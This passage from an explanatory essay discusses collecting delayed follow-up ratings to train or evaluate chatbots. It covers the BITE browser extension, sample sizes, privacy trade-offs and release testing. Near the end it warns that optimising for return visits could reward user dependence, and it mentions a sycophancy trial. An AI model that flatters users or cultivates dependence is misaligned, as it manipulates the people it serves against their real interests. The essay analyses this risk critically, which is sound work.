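A developer could instead wait until people have acted on an answer and then ask them about it. Gebreegziabher and colleagues built BITE, the browser extension from the two-week trial, to do this. It watches for events related to conversations on nine topics, such as travel, shopping and job applications. The researchers don't train a model on the second ratings or assume that they are correct.

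Collecting enough ratings needn't be an obstacle. BITE collected 71 follow-up ratings from eight people in two weeks. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons to train a chatbot for each task. At BITE's rate, about 560 people could supply that many ratings in four weeks, and a company with hundreds of millions of users could find that many volunteers.

The delay creates harder problems. The effects of bad career advice might take years to appear, and by then the company may have replaced the model. The outcome also depends on many things besides the answer. A holiday can go badly because it rained, and people may blame the chatbot that suggested the destination. After a month of daily use, a person's satisfaction reflects dozens of conversations, so it is hard to tell which answers training should encourage.

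Long-term measures may therefore be more useful for deciding whether to release a model than for training it. A company could give two versions to separate groups for a month and compare how the groups fared, without working out which answers caused which effects. It would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, the size of the difference in satisfaction with friends in the sycophancy trial. The main drawback would be a month's delay, which is a long time when companies release new models every few weeks.

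Asking later also reduces privacy, because software must observe people's later behaviour to know when to ask. BITE keeps browsing records on the user's own computer, and asks permission before sharing the part between the conversation and the later event. People seem to prefer being asked. In *PRISM-X*, participants rated methods that learn from their explicit judgments at 74 out of 100 for acceptability, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics, chat history or psychological traits. If a company inferred satisfaction from browsing alone, it wouldn't have to bother users with questions, but they would probably object more.

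Later ratings could also reward attachment. In the four-week trial, people grew sadder about the end of their weekly conversations even as they felt less understood. A company that trained its models to maximise return visits, or the share of users who would miss the chatbot, might encourage dependence while believing it was measuring long-term value. People who are used to a style may also rate it highly for that reason alone. Asking about outcomes, such as whether the booking was right, whether the code still works, or how satisfied people are with their friends, is safer than asking what people like.

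OpenAI has taken some steps in this direction. It promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, and it took part in the 28-day trial of ChatGPT. But people became more willing to confide in an AI during that trial, which could count as a success or a warning depending on the measure the company chose.
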